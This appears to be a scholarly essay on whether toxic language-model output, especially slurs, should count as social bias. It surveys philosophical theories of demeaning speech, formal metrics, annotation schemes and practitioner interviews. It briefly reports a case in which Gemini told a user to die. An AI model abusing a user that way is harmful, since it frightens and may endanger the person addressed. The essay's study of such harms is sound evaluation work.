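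Slurs make it hard to separate harm to individuals from harm to groups. Corvi and colleagues list hurling slurs at individuals as a way of doing individual harm, yet their example of a demeaning slur is a bare exclamation that names no group. If a chatbot calls a user an ableist slur over a spelling mistake, the target is one person, who may have no disability. But the word insults the user only because it likens them to disabled people and presents disabled people as inferior. That is a good reason to count it as an attack on the group as well. Otherwise, no slur would count as representational harm as long as the model used it against someone outside the group.

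The definitions don't require comparing one output with another. Corvi and colleagues consider whether a behaviour occurs, not how its frequency differs between groups. They acknowledge this as a limitation and believe the framework could cover such differences with some adaptation. Katzman and colleagues show that demeaning, at least, can be identified with or without comparing groups. An evaluator can check whether an image tagger's vocabulary contains racial epithets, or whether the tagger applies "beautiful" more often to white people than to others.

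### Subordination, dignity and discrimination

Several philosophers have argued, without reference to language models, that speech can lower a group's standing. In "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts" (1993), Rae Langton defended the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's claim that pornography subordinates women. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's handout on the paper, this means that pornography is itself an act of subordination and doesn't merely cause it. An article in *Populo Volume 2 Issue 1* lists three features of such an act: it ranks people as inferior, permits discrimination against them, and deprives them of powers and rights. When the words "Whites only" determine who may vote, they do all three to Black people.

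Most slurs clearly do only the first. For the rest, Langton relies on the speaker's authority. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, she discussed *Der Stürmer*, the Nazi newspaper that ranked Jews as vermin, and said it mattered that the paper was influential and seemed to have official backing. Her theory therefore supports the claim that hate speech can subordinate people, but it does not show that every slur does. Corvi and colleagues avoid the problem of authority by locating the harm in the effects of speech, but they then need to explain what those effects are.

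In *Dignity and Defamation* (2010), Jeremy Waldron argues that laws against hate speech are justified because it damages people's dignity. By dignity he means a person's social status as "a member of society in good standing", which he distinguishes from offence, a matter of distress. This distinction helps the case for counting hate speech as bias because it explains why hate speech is more than severe rudeness. Perspective's definition of toxicity concerns comments that might make someone leave a discussion, while Waldron is concerned with whether people can go about their lives assured that others accept them as equals, an assurance he calls a public good.

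Waldron describes several ways to attack a group's standing. One is a factual claim, as in the leaflet Joseph Beauharnais distributed in Chicago, which associated Black people with rape, robbery and drugs. Another is the use of degrading images, such as posters in an English town in the 1970s that depicted Britons of African ancestry as apes. A third is a notice such as "Christians only". When the US Supreme Court upheld Beauharnais's conviction in 1952, Justice Hugo Black objected that criminal libel concerned individuals, "not huge groups". Waldron replies that the concern is ultimately for individuals, because each member needs a basic standing in society and attacks on the group put that standing at risk.

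Waldron's theory fits chatbots less well than posters. He worries most about printed or posted words that become part of everybody's surroundings, and less about speech that dies away. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his later description of hate speech as action "performed in public, with a public orientation". A slur in a private chat meets neither condition unless the user publishes it. A popular model may repeat a slur to very many people, but they read it separately, unlike people who walk past the same poster.

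In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. Reinhardt (2024), in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, retells her example from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. Prisons under apartheid made Black prisoners wear shorts and gave long trousers to white and Asian prisoners. Shorts suited the climate, so they may have been no disadvantage, but they marked Black men as boys. On Hellman's account, the rule was wrong regardless of what officials intended or how the prisoners felt about it.

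This gives some support, besides how people use the word "bias", for counting representational harm as bias, but it leaves a gap. Hellman asks which distinctions between people are wrong. Even if every wrongful distinction demeans somebody, it does not follow that everything demeaning is discrimination. One could agree with all of Hellman's book and still call a slur an insult rather than discrimination. Harassment law has had to deal with the same gap.

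Hellman's idea of demeaning is comparative, because it means denying that people are equal to others. Reinhardt extends the theory by arguing that no comparison is necessary and that withholding the respect that, according to Kant, everyone can claim is enough. This may better explain why slurs are wrong, but it applies equally to Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, which withheld respect from him without ranking any group. Anyone who uses the theory to count slurs as bias has to keep Hellman's comparison, because without it the theory can't distinguish a slur from a personal insult.

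### Harm in people's minds

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, challenge the step from ranking to harm. Most of the definitions they surveyed point to visible behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination, and leave unclear whether biased output causes inequality or only reflects it. They instead place representational harm in people's mental representations, in changes to beliefs, judgements, feelings and emotions that may hurt someone. They treat behaviour as evidence of the harm, not as the harm itself. In one of their examples, an algorithm rates a loan applicant as a credit risk but approves the loan. The applicant loses no money but may come away with an unfairly low opinion of themselves.

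On this account, a slur is at most a cause of representational harm, and whether it has caused any is an empirical question. Chien and Danks suggest measuring the harm with established psychological scales, such as those for social anxiety or stress. They admit this would be difficult, because researchers might have to question users before and after a conversation, and tracing a lasting effect to one chat could take years of follow-up.

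Corvi and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, since their taxonomy classifies what systems do and Chien and Danks's classifies what happens to people. The approaches can still disagree about an output. If a tester reads a slur and is unmoved, Corvi and colleagues can say that the output entrenched a hierarchy, while Chien and Danks would want evidence that it changed somebody's mind. Corvi and colleagues' approach is far more practical for evaluating a model before release, because it requires only the text. But showing that an output entrenched a hierarchy in the world requires the kind of evidence that Chien and Danks ask for. A more cautious argument is that slurs tend to do representational harm, which may be enough to call them bias.

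### Can a language model rank anyone?

By the conventions readers use with other people, a slur is contemptuous even when it comes from a language model, which has no contempt to express. Many theories of speech acts base the meaning of an utterance on the speaker's intention. Corvi and colleagues accept that models have no intentions, so they base meaning on "uptake", the process by which a reader interprets the words. As Reinhardt points out, Hellman's theory leads to the same result because it never required an intention to demean.

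A more serious difficulty is that chatbots may lack authority. Langton compares subordination to a verdict, such as a tennis umpire's call of "Fault!", and a spectator who shouts the same word has not ruled on anything. Corvi and colleagues cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who argue that chatbots should not make declarations, such as pronouncing a couple married, because they lack the authority to bring such changes about. But Langton does not limit authority to official positions. *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (Langton 2015) includes quack doctors and presidential candidates among those whose words can make something permissible. A quack has authority only because patients believe he has it, and users may believe the same of a chatbot. Chien and Danks note that chatbots usually answer without naming the people or sources behind the answer, which makes them seem neutral and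 objective.

This reply works better for some outputs than for others. A user who has had a dozen sensible answers may well trust a confident, polite remark about what women are good at. A sudden slur is more likely to look like a malfunction and make the model lose any authority it had. If so, Langton's theory applies more readily to polite stereotypes than to slurs, which is a problem for anyone who considers slurs the clearest case of bias. Corvi and colleagues avoid this problem because they do not make authority a condition.

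### Slurs against dominant groups

There are slurs for white people, men and members of majority religions. These slurs express contempt, so they seem to rank their targets below others, but it is hard to see how they would reinforce a hierarchy that already has those targets at the top. Corvi and colleagues accept that language about identity can disrupt harmful hierarchies as well as entrench them. On a strict reading of their definition, a slur against a dominant group does no representational harm. Hellman reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that she thinks one person can demean another only from a position of power.

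Supporters can accept this and say that such slurs are toxic and are hate speech, but are not bias. That position is consistent and follows from taking hierarchy seriously, but it requires developers to decide which groups are dominant, and the answer changes with place. A religious majority in one country may be a persecuted minority in the next, and the same model is used in both. The history of the law in the Beauharnais case shows how disputed such judgements can be. Waldron notes that before Illinois used the law against a white supremacist, the authorities had used it against Jehovah's Witnesses, a small and unpopular minority, for their attacks on the Roman Catholic Church.

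The alternative is to drop the condition about power, as Reinhardt does. Reinhardt argues that a person can demean others without having power over them, by failing to show due respect. Chien and Danks also write that language models can harm "minority and majority groups alike". Dropping the condition makes the rule simpler to apply, since any slur against any group counts. But it also removes the reason for calling a slur bias and not just an insult to many people at once, which was that the slur helps keep a group in a subordinate position. The argument for counting slurs as bias is strongest for subordinate groups, and for other groups it depends largely on a decision to apply the same rule to everyone.

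### The argument and the four cases

The argument best fits slurs against ethnic groups. If the group is subordinate, a single answer containing the slur is enough to count as bias, and the evaluator doesn't need to check what the chatbot writes about anyone else.

The argument does not cover Gemini's message to Reddy. Telling someone to die is cruel and may be worse for that person than a slur, but the message attacked Reddy as an individual. Corvi and colleagues would call this a harm of individual characterisation. The argument therefore supports counting hate speech as bias, but not all toxicity.

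The manager's advice is polite, but it still counts as bias. It presents women as alike in being caring and as different from men, and it treats caring as part of what a real woman is like, so it meets each part of the definition of stereotyping. It counts even though it is a compliment, because Corvi and colleagues include positive and neutral stereotypes. An attractive feature of the argument is that it identifies a fault shared by the slur and the polite advice, which a measure of rudeness would miss.

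A gay man who posts a reclaimed slur about himself is not ranking gay people as inferior, so his post is neither demeaning nor biased. Corvi and colleagues, like Rauh and colleagues, do not make this exception for chatbots, and they class a joke in FairPrism that relies on a reclaimed anti-gay slur as demeaning. That judgment does not fit every case in which a chatbot outputs the word. If the man asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in his post and it leaves the slur in, a reader would normally attribute the word to him.

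## The case for treating toxicity as separate from bias

Researchers who separate toxicity from bias hold that a reader can recognise toxicity in a single text, whereas bias is a difference in how a model treats groups, which appears only across many texts. They therefore reject the argument that one output containing a slur is enough to show bias. On their view, a model can have either property without the other.

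Researchers still classify toxicity both ways, as a type of bias and as a separate problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists "pejorative language" and hate speech among the types of bias, in nearly the same words as Gallegos and colleagues. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses Perspective's definition of toxicity, which doesn't mention social groups, and gives toxicity its own section and scores.

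### One output or many

The distinction between toxicity and bias comes partly from work on controlling what language models write. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) separates two kinds of constraint that a developer can set. A "pointwise" constraint applies to each output, such as requiring every text to be about sport. A "distributional" constraint applies to the whole collection, such as requiring half of the texts to mention a female character.

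Both constraints can take the same mathematical form. Let φ(*x*) be 1 if text *x* has a given feature and 0 if it does not. The sport constraint sets the average of φ at 1.0, and the constraint about female characters sets it at 0.5. An average of 1.0 requires every text to comply, so one text about cooking violates it, but no single text can violate a target of 0.5. A ban on slurs is pointwise, like the sport constraint, because its target is zero and one text containing a slur violates it. Khalifa and colleagues connected social bias with distributional constraints, such as the one about female characters, and called distributional control "key to solving the problem of social biases".

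Rauh and colleagues drew a similar distinction between instance and distributional harm. A slur is harmful by itself. The phrase "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but if a model refers to doctors as male more often than as any other gender when the prompt doesn't specify one, the pattern may be harmful.

A second example shows the same prejudice in two forms. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with a rule against stereotypes. If Sparrow follows the rule, it will not say that women make bad scientists, but it could still mention women only rarely when users ask about notable scientists. Each answer might be accurate and polite, giving the user who received it no grounds to complain.

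But a reader can tell that the statement Sparrow's rule forbids is biased from that statement alone, as with the "pointwise" stereotypes in DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy. Rauh and colleagues found similar statements in StereoSet, a dataset that compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotype and its opposite. Some of the stereotypes are so harmful that a model should never produce them, however high a probability it assigns to the opposite.

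Toxicity is also harder to recognise in a single text than the argument suggests. Rauh and colleagues give the example "They should all be killed", which reads as a call for murder unless the reader knows that the previous sentence was about experiments with a bug. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because the reader needs context rather than a comparison between groups.

Rauh and colleagues then classified 17 benchmarks, of which only four measure instance harms. One is TruthfulQA, which tests for false answers, not abuse, so instance harm is a wider category than toxicity. Another is RealToxicityPrompts, a standard toxicity test that doesn't compare groups of people. Its creators took 100,000 sentences from the web, in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. A model continues the first half, usually 25 times, and Perspective scores each continuation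 for toxicity. The evaluator then reports the highest score and how often at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

Rauh and colleagues also marked RealToxicityPrompts as a test of representational harm, reasoning that it would implicitly penalise hateful statements about particular groups. On this classification, a slur does representational harm, as those who count slurs as bias argue. It is also visible in one output and calls for a different kind of measurement, which is the argument for separating toxicity from bias. Whether to call a slur "bias" depends on whether the word refers to the type of harm or to how the harm appears. Rauh and colleagues do not settle that, but they ask benchmark designers to say what they mean by "bias" and "toxicity" instead of relying on ready-made definitions.

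They aren't entirely consistent about this. Elsewhere in the paper they write that analysing representational harm requires a comparison across groups, which RealToxicityPrompts does not make. In an appendix they add that toxicity doesn't fit neatly under any of their headings. Some insults do representational harm, while abuse that drives certain users out of a conversation could do allocational harm. The appendix seems closer to the truth, because a RealToxicityPrompts score mixes slurs with ordinary swearing and so can rise or fall without any change in how the model portrays a group.

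### The definitions in symbols

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, give the most exact version of the separation. Let *a* stand for the group in a prompt, with *a* = 0 for men and *a* = 1 for women, and let *p*(*x* | *a*) be the probability that the model then writes text *x*. They define bias as the total variation distance between the outputs for the two groups:

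*D* = ½ Σₓ |*p*(*x* | *a* = 0) − *p*(*x* | *a* = 1)|

The sum runs over all possible texts. *D* is 0 if the model writes the same things about both groups, and 1 if the two sets of texts do not overlap. In practice, an evaluator uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for", and averages over many pairs.

Suppose a model continues "The man worked as a" with "doctor" 60% of the time, "teacher" 30% and "nurse" 10%. It continues "The woman worked as a" with the same words 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. The model is biased, although none of the three words is toxic.

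Toxicity is the average probability that an output is toxic, according to a classifier:

*T* = (1/*N*) Σₓ *p*(toxic | *x*)

Here *N* is the number of texts the model generated. Each text has its own score, and the formula has no term for a group, which is why Yang and colleagues call toxicity an "inherent" property of text.

The two definitions can still meet. Yang and colleagues distinguish "local" bias, a difference in the probabilities of words, from "global" bias, a difference in some property of the whole text, such as how positive it is. Toxicity can be that property. If a model's texts about women are more toxic than its texts about men, the difference is a global bias, and the model is both toxic and biased. Four examples show the possible combinations:

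| Output | Toxic? | Biased? |
|---|---|---|
| A man is known for his skill in building a house; a woman is known for a stupid action, described with a swear word | Yes | Yes, because toxicity differs |
| A man is energetic all day; a woman stays in a depressed mood | No | Yes, because sentiment differs |
| A man is an experienced doctor; a woman is a beautiful nurse | No | Yes, because the choice of words differs |
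| A character tells a friend, "you have no balls or money or friends" | Yes | No |

Every example of bias is a pair of outputs, while the example of pure toxicity is a single sentence. Even one pair can't establish bias, since a model could insult one woman and praise one man by chance, and Yang and colleagues say themselves that bias requires multiple outputs. They correctly describe the toxic example as having no target group, but it is less neutral than they suggest because the insult equates courage with male anatomy.

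They distinguish bias from toxicity by checking for "any differences towards different demographic groups". If a model produces more microaggressions (small, everyday slights) towards women than towards men, it has a gender bias. If it produces them towards all groups, or towards no group in particular, it is "toxic but not biased". That category includes both a chatbot that abuses every religion and one that swears at a user over a spelling mistake.

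Defining bias as "any differences" is also too broad. A model that mentions pregnancy more often in stories about women has a total variation distance above zero, but that difference shouldn't be corrected. Rauh and colleagues raise a similar problem with tests that compare how positive a model's texts are about different groups. Texts that mention slavery are likely to be negative and to concern particular groups, so forcing the groups' scores to match could erase history. Bias has to mean an unfair difference, and the formula can't be used to determine which differences are unfair.

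Yang and colleagues defined toxicity and bias separately in order to build a method that reduces both at once, though they concede that one could regard every biased output as a microaggression that adds to a toxic environment.

### Two models, two rankings

A hypothetical comparison shows why the separation matters. Two models each write as many texts about men as about women. Model A insults its subjects in 5% of the texts about each gender. Model B does so in 1% of its texts about men and 3% of those about women.

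| | Insults men | Insults women | Toxicity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Model B | 1% | 3% | 2% | 2 points |

Model B is less toxic but more biased than Model A, so an evaluator who reported only one of these scores would recommend a different model depending on which score they chose. Model B is still better for both men and women. A woman who wanted to avoid insults should choose it, even though it treats women worse than men.

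Some researchers already measure bias as a gap in toxicity. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) average the toxicity of a model's texts about each subgroup, then add up how far each subgroup's average is from the overall average. The sum is |5 − 5| + |5 − 5| = 0 for Model A and |1 − 2| + |3 − 2| = 2 for Model B. Dasu and colleagues warn that low average toxicity "does not necessarily imply low bias", as with Model B.

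The size of the gap depends on how an evaluator expresses it. Model B insults women three times as often as men, but it can still pass a test of demographic parity, a common fairness measure that compares groups' chances of a good outcome. *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* (2023) uses a version in which one group's chance must be more than 80% of the other's. If the good outcome is a text without an insult, Model B's rates are 97% for women and 99% for men. Their ratio is 0.98, well above the threshold.

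The gap between groups also depends on which outputs the evaluator counts, so the same model could look clearly biased or almost unbiased. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports a test with 20 continuations per prompt. When only the most toxic continuation counted, texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans were 1.32 times as toxic as texts about European Americans. When the ten most toxic counted, the ratio fell to 1.05.

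A bias score also requires a choice of what to compare, and that choice can change what the score means. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measures toxicity as the share of a model's texts for each subgroup that a classifier flags. One of its datasets had no prompts sorted by subgroup, so the researchers told the model to adopt the persona of a member of each subgroup. A higher figure for one persona may mean that the model portrays that group as more abusive, not that it abuses the group more. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) instead compares prompts about "we" with prompts about "they" for 240 social groups. Every model was slightly more toxic about "they". If a model showed this hostility to outsiders to the same degree for all 240 groups, it would be biased when "we" is compared with "they" but not when the groups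 are compared with each other.

Gaps between groups can still be real, but they are harder to establish than toxicity, especially when abuse is rare. If a model uses a slur in 4 of every 10,000 replies about one group and 1 of every 10,000 about another, a tester who reads 1,000 replies about each has roughly a 60% chance of seeing no slur. One slur would be enough to report toxicity, but showing that the rates differ would take many thousands more replies. Liang and colleagues found in HELM that toxic output was very rare on ordinary tasks, but stressed that even rare cases can do acute harm.

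### Fewer insults or equal insults

Toxicity and bias also call for different goals. Rauh and colleagues suggest reducing instance harms overall, while the comparisons used for distributional harms imply a goal of parity between groups. A model that never insults anyone meets both goals for insults, but if some insults remain, the goals can conflict. Even a model that produces no insults could be biased in other ways, such as by portraying every doctor as a man.

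Parity is a poor goal by itself. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise fairness methods that "level down", or close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Raising Model B's rate of insults against men to 3% would do this without helping women. Mittelstadt and colleagues blame the practice of measuring fairness only as equality, and they propose minimum standards that a system must meet for every group.

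For insults, such a standard might be that no more than 3% of the texts about any group insult it. Model B would pass and Model A would fail, even though Model A has the smaller gap between groups. This seems a better rule than parity for anything as undesirable as an insult, because a model gets no credit for spreading abuse evenly. It does require figures for each group, which a single toxicity score does not provide.

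### A model that insults every group equally

The main objection to separating toxicity from bias is that, under Yang and colleagues' rule, a model that uses slurs against every group at the same rate is toxic but unbiased. Critics find that conclusion absurd.

One argument is that slurs against different groups can appear at equal rates without causing equal harm. A slur against Black people in the United States carries a history of slavery and segregation that a slur against white people does not. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* treats the harm as the further entrenchment of a social hierarchy. Two equally frequent slurs can differ greatly in how much they entrench that hierarchy, so counting them as equal hides the inequality that a bias test should find.

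Defenders of the separation can respond by comparing harms instead of counts. If a slur against one group does four times as much harm as a slur against another, a model that uses each in 5% of texts does much more harm to the first group and is therefore biased. This keeps the definition of bias as a difference, but somebody has to decide how much worse one slur is than another, which is as disputable as deciding which groups are dominant. The statistical definition appealed to people largely because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

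The other reason to treat toxicity separately is that "unbiased" sounds like approval. *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* points out that demographic parity can be satisfied when two groups both suffer a great deal of injustice, whereas true fairness would mean that neither suffers any. Discrimination law has a similar problem with employers who abuse everyone.

Those who separate the two concepts can reply that the model is still unacceptable because it is toxic. It would have a terrible toxicity score, and no sensible developer would release it. Calling it unbiased means only that it lacks one particular fault. Separating toxicity from bias does not require thinking that toxicity matters less.

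This is a good reply to the charge that the separation excuses abusive models, provided that evaluators run both tests. If a contract or regulation covers only bias, whether anyone checks for slurs depends on whether slurs count as bias. The reply is weaker against the complaint that the separation misdescribes what is wrong. A model that produces personal insults in 5% of its texts can have the same toxicity score as one that produces ethnic slurs in 5%. But the slurs also present whole groups as inferior, and neither the toxicity score nor the gap between groups measures this.

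Researchers can measure harm to a group without comparing it to another group. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) compares the probabilities a model assigns to implicitly harmful and benign statements about the same marginalised group. It covers 13 groups but compares none of them with a majority, partly because social psychologists may never agree on what a majority is. A model that was equally hostile to all 13 would score badly on every one. A statistical effect, measured over many sentences, therefore need not be a gap between groups.

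### The separation and the four cases

On this view, a reader can tell that the chatbot's ethnic slur is toxic by reading it once, but can't tell whether the chatbot is biased until someone has tested it many times on other groups. Many people will find this too cautious, particularly members of the targeted group, who would reasonably say that they don't need to know how the model treats everyone else.

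Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy is the best example for treating toxicity as separate from bias. The message is extremely toxic but has no clear group target, so classifying it requires a category that does not depend on groups. It could be part of a bias only if Gemini sent such messages more often to some groups of users than to others, and a single conversation cannot show that.

To test for bias in the advice to the manager who is told that women are naturally caring, an evaluator would change "women" to "men" in the conversation and compare the answers over many attempts. The model would probably recommend different jobs, which would be bias without toxicity, like the doctor and the nurse in the example by Yang and colleagues. But the evaluator hardly needs this test, because the advice already contrasts women with men. One text therefore shows a difference between groups, contrary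 to the claim that bias appears only across many texts.

Separating toxicity from bias also helps with the gay man's reclaimed slur, which a classifier may wrongly flag. Yang and colleagues met a similar difficulty with the sentence "that's gay!" and left open whether the word is offensive there. If a classifier flags harmless posts by gay men more often than harmless posts by other people, it is itself biased, as Rauh and colleagues note of Perspective. Describing that fault requires two separate concepts, because the classifier's task is to detect toxicity and its error is treating groups unequally.

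## The middle view: classify by target, or name the specific harm

Someone can think that a slur against an ethnic group is bias but that Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy is not. The simplest way to hold both views is to classify toxicity by its target. Toxicity directed at a group then counts as bias, while profanity and personal insults are toxic but not bias. Gemini's message is still toxic under this approach, which defines toxicity more broadly than Gallegos and colleagues and *CEB* do.

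Another compromise avoids the headings altogether and asks evaluators to say whom an output harms and how.

### Directed and generalised abuse

The idea of sorting by target comes from research on detecting abuse in social media posts. Research teams had labelled similar posts in contradictory ways, so that one team's hate speech was merely offensive to another. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, argued that two questions account for most of the differences. Is the abuse directed at a specific person or organisation, or generalised to a whole category of people? And is it explicit, or does it rely on sarcasm, euphemism or ambiguity? Their examples, some of them paraphrased here, fill a grid:

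| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Go kill yourself"; a string of ethnic and anti-gay slurs aimed at one user | Sarcastic praise for a beauty contestant's intelligence |
| Generalised | A post with a racial slur that asks who cares about another Black person's death | A remark that "most of them", meaning an ethnic group, are only good at mowing lawns |

Waseem and colleagues wanted to help researchers build better classifiers, and they didn't define bias. Their distinction between directed and generalised abuse isn't enough to define it, because telling someone to kill themselves and aiming an ethnic slur at one user are both directed abuse. If only generalised abuse counted as bias, no slur aimed at a single person would count.

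Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, closed this gap by asking whether the abuse is connected to the target's membership of a group. On their account, "They should lock you up!" is threatening but isn't hate speech, even if the person happens to belong to a targeted group. Adding a slur for that group makes it hate speech, because the slur connects the threat to the membership. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* makes the same distinction in defining demeaning. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning*, include the distinction in their typology, which has separate values for purely personal abuse, abuse of a person as a group member, and abuse of a whole group. On the middle view, all of these except purely personal abuse are bias.

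*FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) applied a scheme of this kind to language model output. Its dataset has 5,000 examples of AI-generated English text about gender and sexuality, each with the human text that prompted it. Three annotators rated every example for stereotyping and for demeaning content, named the group concerned, and noted whether the text generalised about that group or targeted an individual. Personal attacks unrelated to a group had a separate label so annotators would not confuse them with demeaning content.

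Fleisig and colleagues used these labels to compare three classifiers for toxicity or hate speech on the AI-generated texts. The classifiers' overall F1 scores, which combine how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often its flags are right, were almost identical, at 0.58 to 0.60. But on texts that contained only stereotyping, one classifier was right 64% of the time and the other two 25% and 22%. On texts that were only demeaning, all three were right between 46% and 52% of the time. The type of harm therefore matters to anyone choosing a filter, whether or not they call it bias. Sorting toxicity by target covers only part of bias because it misses polite stereotypes.

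### Hard cases

People sometimes use a group's name as a general insult, for example by calling a dull film "gay". Two datasets handle comparable cases in opposite ways. *Developing a Multilingual Annotated Corpus of Misogyny and Aggression* (2020) treats sexual insults as gendered even when the attack is unrelated to the target's gender, on the grounds that they reinforce a view of women as sexual objects. *Korean Online Hate Speech Dataset for Multilabel Classification* (2022) covers expressions of hatred for men that have become general slang. It classes them as hate speech when the writer is attacking men, and as ordinary malicious comments otherwise.

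Schouten and colleagues' analysis supports the first approach. If a writer uses a gendered insult to tell a man to stop being timid, the insult implies that women are timid, even if the writer didn't mean that. This approach is also easier to apply to a language model, because it depends on what the words convey and not on whom a writer had in mind. But an evaluator still has to judge whether readers connect a word with a group. "Idiot" was once a medical term for people with intellectual disabilities, and few readers now make that connection.

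A harder problem for the middle view is abuse that mentions no group but is aimed mostly at members of one. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of 63 datasets, gives the example of female politicians, who may receive more personal abuse than their colleagues. The messages may be motivated by gender without mentioning it. A rule that looks for a group target in each text would classify such messages as personal insults. The pattern wouldn't show up in 62 of the 63 datasets either, because they label posts individually.

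Fleisig and colleagues allow for this, saying that personal attacks may also be demeaning if a model produces them disproportionately when the human text mentions particular groups. That amendment is sensible, but it again requires comparing groups, which sorting by target seemed to make unnecessary.

Reclaimed slurs refer to a group without attacking it, and the datasets mostly agree that they are not hateful. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, includes reclaimed slurs that members of the groups concerned first checked for realism. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), a later set written with the help of language models, tells annotators that reclaimed slurs are not hateful. In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) put "non-hateful slurs" in a separate category outside abuse. Their annotators read about 25,000 Reddit entries in the order of the conversation,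 which makes it much easier to see how someone is using a word.

The speaker's membership of the group isn't quite enough to settle the matter, because their purpose also counts. Khurana and colleagues distinguish a speaker who reclaims a slur to reject the insult from one who uses it to justify contempt for their own group, and they would exempt only the first. With chatbots, even repeating a user's word can be contentious. Some FairPrism annotators objected to outputs that reused a derogatory term from the human text without otherwise demeaning anyone.

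The datasets disagree most about political and occupational groups. "Liberals are so pathetic" plainly attacks a group, but it is debatable whether attacks on political groups count as bias.

- Vidgen and colleagues say no. They separate identities, such as race or religion, from affiliations, which are "more or less" voluntary and include political parties and jobs.
- *GPT-HateCheck* also places abuse of professions outside hate speech, because they are not protected groups.
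- Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, say yes. They count professions, parties and political movements as identity groups, and "Liberals are stupid" is one of their examples of identity abuse.

The choice greatly affects the numbers. Parent and colleagues relabelled 798 tweets, most of them abusive but without slurs or profanity, and classed 395 as abuse of an identity group. Many of the examples they print concern American political groups, so a definition that excluded such groups would probably remove a good part of that total. Even with written guidelines, their five annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

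The fact that people choose their affiliations is a weak reason for excluding them, because people can also leave a religion, which Vidgen and colleagues treat as an identity. A better reason is that abuse of doctors or liberals usually doesn't reinforce a lasting hierarchy. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* takes roughly this view. It focuses on broadly experienced hierarchies such as race and gender, but accepts that hierarchies of interest groups or sports teams can do harm on a smaller scale. However, in some countries people can lose their jobs or freedom for belonging to the wrong party, and abuse of party members there looks much more like ethnic abuse.

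Khurana and colleagues advise whoever defines hate speech to choose the groups it covers based on the task. A tool for enforcing Belgian law, for instance, would have to include groups defined by language, while a Dutch one would not. A definition can also leave out dominant groups, protect them like any others, or protect them under stricter conditions, perhaps only against calls for violence. Leaving these choices open reflects the disagreement about them, but it means that two evaluators who both classify by target can report very different amounts of bias for the same model.

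### Naming the harm instead

If "bias" means different things in different evaluations, evaluators could describe the specific harm instead. Blodgett and colleagues' review of 146 papers is the main evidence that they should. The team searched the main archive of language technology research for "bias" and "fairness", followed citations, and sorted each paper twice, by the harm that motivated it and by what its method measured or reduced.

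In the survey, 16% of the papers gave a vague motivation or none. Another group, 32%, showed no apparent ethical concern and often treated bias as a cause of poor performance, such as errors in translation. Some papers named an immediate harm like stereotyping but justified the work by a more distant harm that they often did not measure, such as unfair screening of job applications.

The review also shows how easily a broad category can obscure work on slurs. Blodgett and colleagues had one category for stereotyping and another for all other representational harms. The second included denigrating language, unequal system performance, and text that misrepresents the make-up of the population. They couldn't divide it further because most of the papers in it were too unclear. Fifty-two papers had motives in this second category, but readers can't tell how many of them were about slurs.

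Blodgett and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state why a behaviour is harmful, how, and to whom. They should ground this in existing scholarship on how language maintains social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as serious even when no job or loan is at stake. They should also learn from the people the systems affect, and question who gets to decide what developers build. Otherwise, they warn, researchers may measure "only what is convenient to measure".

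In the ethnic slur case, an evaluator following this advice might write that the chatbot insults members of the group and presents them to every reader as inferior. Gemini's message abused a user and told him to die, which could frighten or endanger him. The manager's adviser steers women towards reception jobs, which may keep them out of better ones. An evaluator can describe all three harms without the words "bias" or "toxicity", and each description suggests a different test.

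An evaluator who describes the harm must still decide whether a slur is harmful because of the insult itself, the hierarchy behind it, or the fact that one group receives more slurs than another. Evaluators can still disagree about this, but the reader can now see which reason each has chosen. Blodgett and colleagues ask only that people who use the word "bias" explain what they mean by it.

### What practitioners need

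Detailed descriptions are useful only if the people who test models can turn them into measurements. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) and *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) evidently report on the same 12 interviews, held between June and August 2024 with people who evaluate systems based on language models. Half of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, and the others at start-ups, large firms in other industries and a nonprofit.

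Eleven of the 12 participants doubted whether public datasets and tools measure what they should. One had rejected a dataset for gender bias in hate speech detection because many of its samples merely contained gender words. Eleven also found the available measures too general for their own products, citing, for example, data labelled "hate speech" with no record of the group attacked. Results were also hard to interpret. One participant said "you end up with a number", and someone then has to decide when that number is bad enough to matter.

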